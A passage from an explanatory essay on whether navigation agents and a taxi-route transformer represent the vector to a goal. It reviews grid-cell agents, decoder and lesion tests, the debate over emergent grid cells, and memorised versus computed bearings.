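The decoded direction is relative to the room, not to the agent. In the running example, the goal starts 45° to the left of the agent's heading. After the agent turns 30° to the left, the goal's direction is still 45° in the room's frame but 15° to the left in the agent's frame. Decoding the room-relative direction therefore tested for the result of the subtraction, but not for the result of the rotation that steering requires.

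Banino and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true values, and they report it mainly as an advantage over two other agents. The place-cell agent receives the exact activity of the place and head direction units for its current position and for the goal. The A3C agent, named after its training algorithm, receives no location codes.

| Setting | Compared with | Advantage for distance | Advantage for direction |
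|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena | Place-cell agent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Multi-room maze | Place-cell agent | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Multi-room maze | A3C agent | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The place-cell agent has at least as much information about both locations, so its lower scores must come from the form of the information or from what the network does with it. The gap to the A3C agent is harder to interpret, because an agent's location alone predicts much of its displacement from the goal. An agent near the east wall, for example, will usually find its goal to the west. If the agent and the goal are each equally likely to be anywhere in a square, the agent's east–west position and its east–west displacement from the goal have a correlation of magnitude 0.71. A network that relayed its location code and ignored the goal would therefore score higher than a network with no location code.

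The training of the grid network also makes the comparison easy for the decoder. At position $x$, a place unit with its centre at $\mu_i$ has a target activity $c_i$ proportional to $e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of its field. For any two units,

$$\log\frac{c_i}{c_j} = \frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)\cdot x}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The squared term in $x$ cancels, so the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates. The grid network predicts these activities by taking weighted sums of the grid code and normalising them, so the logarithm of the ratio of two predictions is also a weighted sum of the grid code. If the predictions are accurate, the agent's coordinates are therefore weighted sums of the grid code too.

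A linear decoder with access to both codes can subtract a weighted sum of one from a weighted sum of the other to get the displacement in the room's frame. A policy network with random weights might preserve enough of both codes for this to work, just as it would preserve a supplied vector. The displacement also gives a good linear estimate of the sine and cosine of the goal's direction. Computing distance requires a nonlinear step, which random units can partly provide.

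Banino and colleagues don't include the natural control, an untrained policy network that receives the same two codes. They did check whether the decoded values matter for behaviour. In episodes where the decoder was less accurate, the agent also headed for its goal less accurately over the following steps, but the correlation was only about 0.22, or 5% of the variance.

### A false goal and damaged codes

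The best evidence that the agent compares its current grid code with the goal's comes from replacing the goal code. Banino and colleagues froze a trained agent's weights and let it reach the goal six times in the square arena. They then swapped the stored goal code for one recorded at a random place it had visited. The agent went directly to that place and circled there, although the goal wasn't there. They show the agent's path but don't report a success rate.

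An agent that had memorised a route to the real goal would have returned to that goal. An agent can take a direct path to an arbitrary new place only if its actions depend on both the new code and the current one. This test avoids the decoder's weaknesses because nothing outside the agent does the subtraction.

Banino and colleagues also trained an agent that never received a goal grid code. It scored 123 points per episode, compared with 289 for the full agent and 112 for the A3C agent. The agent gained little from information about its own location without a goal location to compare it with.

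In a third test they silenced parts of the goal grid code. They had trained this agent with a changing 20% of the code switched off so that it would tolerate the damage. Silencing the quarter of the units with the most grid-like activity reduced its score to 126.1, while silencing a random quarter left it at 152.5. Silencing the same number of units that were active in several patches without forming a grid gave 151.7. The correlation for decoded distance was 0.38 after the grid lesion and 0.45 after the random one. This difference can't come from the agent's knowledge of its own location, because the lesions left the current grid code intact.

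Banino and colleagues spared strongly directional units in the random lesion but don't mention doing so in the grid lesion. Some of the extra damage from the grid lesion could therefore come from lost heading information. The differences are also modest, which they attribute to the agent's practice with incomplete codes.

Together, these tests are evidence that the policy network compares two locations. The grid network, which was trained with supervision, supplies one, and software stores the other.

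### Whether grid-like codes emerge by themselves

Banino and colleagues also claimed that grid-like units emerge when a network learns path integration. In their first network, 129 of the 512 units in the relevant layer (25%) counted as grid-like, and the average across 100 retrained copies was 23%. They found no such units without dropout, which randomly silences half the layer at each training step.

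In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with different designs and training targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit passed the threshold. Networks trained to output plain coordinates didn't develop them, and neither did those trained on simple bump-shaped place units like the ones in Banino and colleagues' targets. Grids depended on a target in which each place unit has an inhibitory ring around its active spot, and the width of the target determined the grid's spacing.

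Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that programmers had built in the grids through such choices, and that path integration alone doesn't produce them. They also cited an earlier critique that found the hexagonal patterns in Banino and colleagues' network indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise (random values smoothed until only broad patches remain). The consistent 23% across retrained copies doesn't rule this out, because smoothed noise could also produce a steady share of grid-like units.

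The dispute went through several rounds of rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) take a middle position in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if they have to do path integration and encode position under biological constraints, mainly that firing rates are low and can't be negative. It is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. They also describe standard recurrent networks that developed grid cells but could still do path integration without them. Units with striped activity patterns seemed to perform the path integration instead.

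The criticism does little to weaken the evidence from the false goal code. Even if the grid-like units are smoothed noise, the code they belong to still identifies the agent's location to within about 12 cm, and the policy network still has to compare two such codes. The criticism does weaken the explanation in terms of lattices and remainders. It also weakens the interpretation of the lesions, because "the most grid-like units" may just be units with a certain coarseness of pattern.

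### A maze agent that sees nine squares

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, by Li Jin and Liu Jia, describes an agent that moves up, down, left or right in a 10 × 10 maze with about 30% of its squares blocked. At each step, the agent's GRU receives only the 3 × 3 patch of squares around the agent and its own previous hidden state. It does not receive the agent's position or the goal's.

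When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze with its memory intact and tries again. The training method changes the network's weights at random and favours the versions with the shortest final routes. In 10,000 new mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time.

Keeping track of a goal is easier here than in a building. The agent has no heading, so no rotation is necessary, and it can see in advance whether a move is blocked. Once it has found the goal, it could update the displacement by adding or subtracting 1 for each move.

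Jin and Jia plotted the hidden states in two or three dimensions instead of decoding this displacement with a probe. They found rings in which the position around the ring often matched a direction. They then turned each route into a grey image, brightest along the path, and used canonical correlation analysis to compare its 441 pixels with the 128 numbers in the hidden state. This method finds a weighted sum of the pixels and a weighted sum of the hidden units that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs. The first five to ten pairs had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9.

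Jin and Jia report correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but a figure caption in their paper describes the first few pairs as strongly correlated. Some correlation is inevitable because the method searches so many combinations. If each of 4,000 recordings contained 128 random numbers and 441 unrelated ones, the first pair would have a correlation of about 0.5 on the data used for the fit. The chance level should be lower for real images, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The trained agent's scores are well above chance, whichever figure is used for random networks.

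These correlations link the hidden state to the route as a whole, not to the goal vector. A network that had stored a list of moves, such as "right, right, up", would also have a hidden state that predicts the route's shape. To get clean recordings, Jin and Jia repeatedly fed the network the observations from a good route and kept the runs in which its actions matched. The hidden state may therefore correlate with the route partly because the network had just received observations from it.

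Jin and Jia's interventions show that the hidden state affects how quickly an agent settles on a good route. An agent normally needed about 250 steps, but only about 50 when they gave it the hidden state that belonged to the best route. The number stayed near 50 when they randomised all dimensions except those that correlated with the route images, and returned to about 250 when they randomised only the correlated dimensions.

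The paper's introduction states that disturbing the key dimensions doubles path length and halves success, but the detailed results don't include those figures. The results do show that randomising the key dimensions removes the benefit of the inserted memory and returns the agent to its normal speed. The memory clearly contains useful information about the route, as the transplanted memories of Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents did.

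In Jin and Jia's experiment, the agent always restarts from the same square, so it never needs more than a stored list of moves. A small change would test for a goal vector: after the agent has learned a maze, start it from a square off its usual route. The stored list would then lead it to the wrong place, while a displacement corrected for the new starting point would still be useful. Banino and colleagues' agent reappears at random places in their main tests, which rules out a fixed list.

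### The goal compass

The third system is a transformer that generates taxi rides through Manhattan. It receives the origin, the destination and the turns taken so far. The origin and destination are arbitrary labels, one for each intersection, so they contain neither coordinates nor a bearing. The model learned from random walks, and its only training objective was to predict the next item in a ride.

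In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas looked in the model's internal states for the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They grouped the states into 16 bins by bearing and subtracted from each state the typical state at that intersection, which reduces the contribution of the taxi's location. They then averaged each bin and combined the averages into a plane in which the angle indicates the bearing.

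They fitted this "goal compass" on 6,000 rides and tested it on 3,000 others. Its median error was lowest at layer 16 of 48, at 18.1°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the model's top-ranked legal move changed in 33.0% of 2,500 prompts, compared with 0.2% when they removed a random plane of the same size. Without the compass, the model also failed to reach distant destinations. These results show that the model uses the bearing. No input contains the bearing, so the model must either calculate it from two locations or recall it.

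### Memorised and computed bearings

A network has memorised a bearing if it stores the answer for a particular pair of places, and it computes the bearing if it derives it from the two locations using a rule that also works for pairs that were not in training. The difference is hard to detect on a fixed map, because training can include the pairs used in the test.

The taxi model always drives on the same map. The map has 4,516 intersections with a learned representation, which make about 20 million ordered pairs, so storing a bearing for every pair would take as many numbers. Storing two coordinates for each intersection takes only 9,032 numbers, and subtraction then gives the bearing for any pair. It seems most plausible that the model memorises the coordinates and computes the bearing from them.

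Some of the evidence fits this. A linear decoder can recover the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from the model's representations with an $R^2$ of 0.988 at layer 6, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in a random network of the same design. The coordinates are available well before layer 16, where the compass is clearest. But Beckmann and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the model uses these coordinates. The 3,000 test rides don't settle the matter either, because a new ride can contain familiar pairs of places. A stricter test would exclude certain pairs of intersections from training, while still including each intersection in other pairs, and then measure the compass's error on the excluded pairs.

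In Banino and colleagues' mazes, the walls, landmarks and goal change with every episode, so the agent can't memorise a single layout. But the place units keep the same centres throughout training, so a given location code always refers to the same position in the maze. A maze on an 11 × 11 grid has at most 14,520 ordered pairs of squares, and the agent trained for a billion steps, so the policy network could have learned the direction for each pair separately.

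A test in larger mazes, of 11 × 17 squares, makes a pure table less likely, because a table would have no entries for the added squares. Without retraining, the agent scored 366.5 points, compared with 175.7 for the place-cell agent and 219.4 for the A3C agent. These episodes lasted 12,600 steps, so the agent scored about 157 points per 5,400 steps, down from 284 in mazes of the usual size. Longer routes explain at least some of the drop. The agent could still have used its camera in the added squares, however, and the score doesn't show how accurate its bearings were.

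The agent also took shortcuts through corridors that had been closed throughout training. This shows that it wasn't just repeating a familiar route, but it could still have been following a memorised bearing for its current square, which would have pointed it towards the same open door.

| System | What changes between episodes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi model | Origin and destination | Streets and intersection labels |
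| Banino and colleagues' agent | Walls, landmarks and goal | The meaning of each location code |
| Jin and Jia's agent | The maze, but not between attempts at it | The size of the grid and the actions |
| Point-goal agent in a new building | Building, goal and origin of the coordinates | The geometry that relates goal and position |

A point-goal agent in a new building needs a general rule, because its coordinates aren't permanently tied to any place. A stored bearing from one particular place to another doesn't help there, which fits Wijmans and colleagues' finding that their single-building agent failed in a new building.

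The taxi model can't be given the equivalent test, because the intersections of another city would have labels it has never learned. But an experimenter could train Banino and colleagues' agent with the place units' coordinate system shifted or rotated at the start of each episode, which would give every spot a new code. If the policy network still went straight to a false goal, it would have to be comparing the codes for its current position and the goal by a general rule, since no pair of codes would belong to a fixed pair of places.
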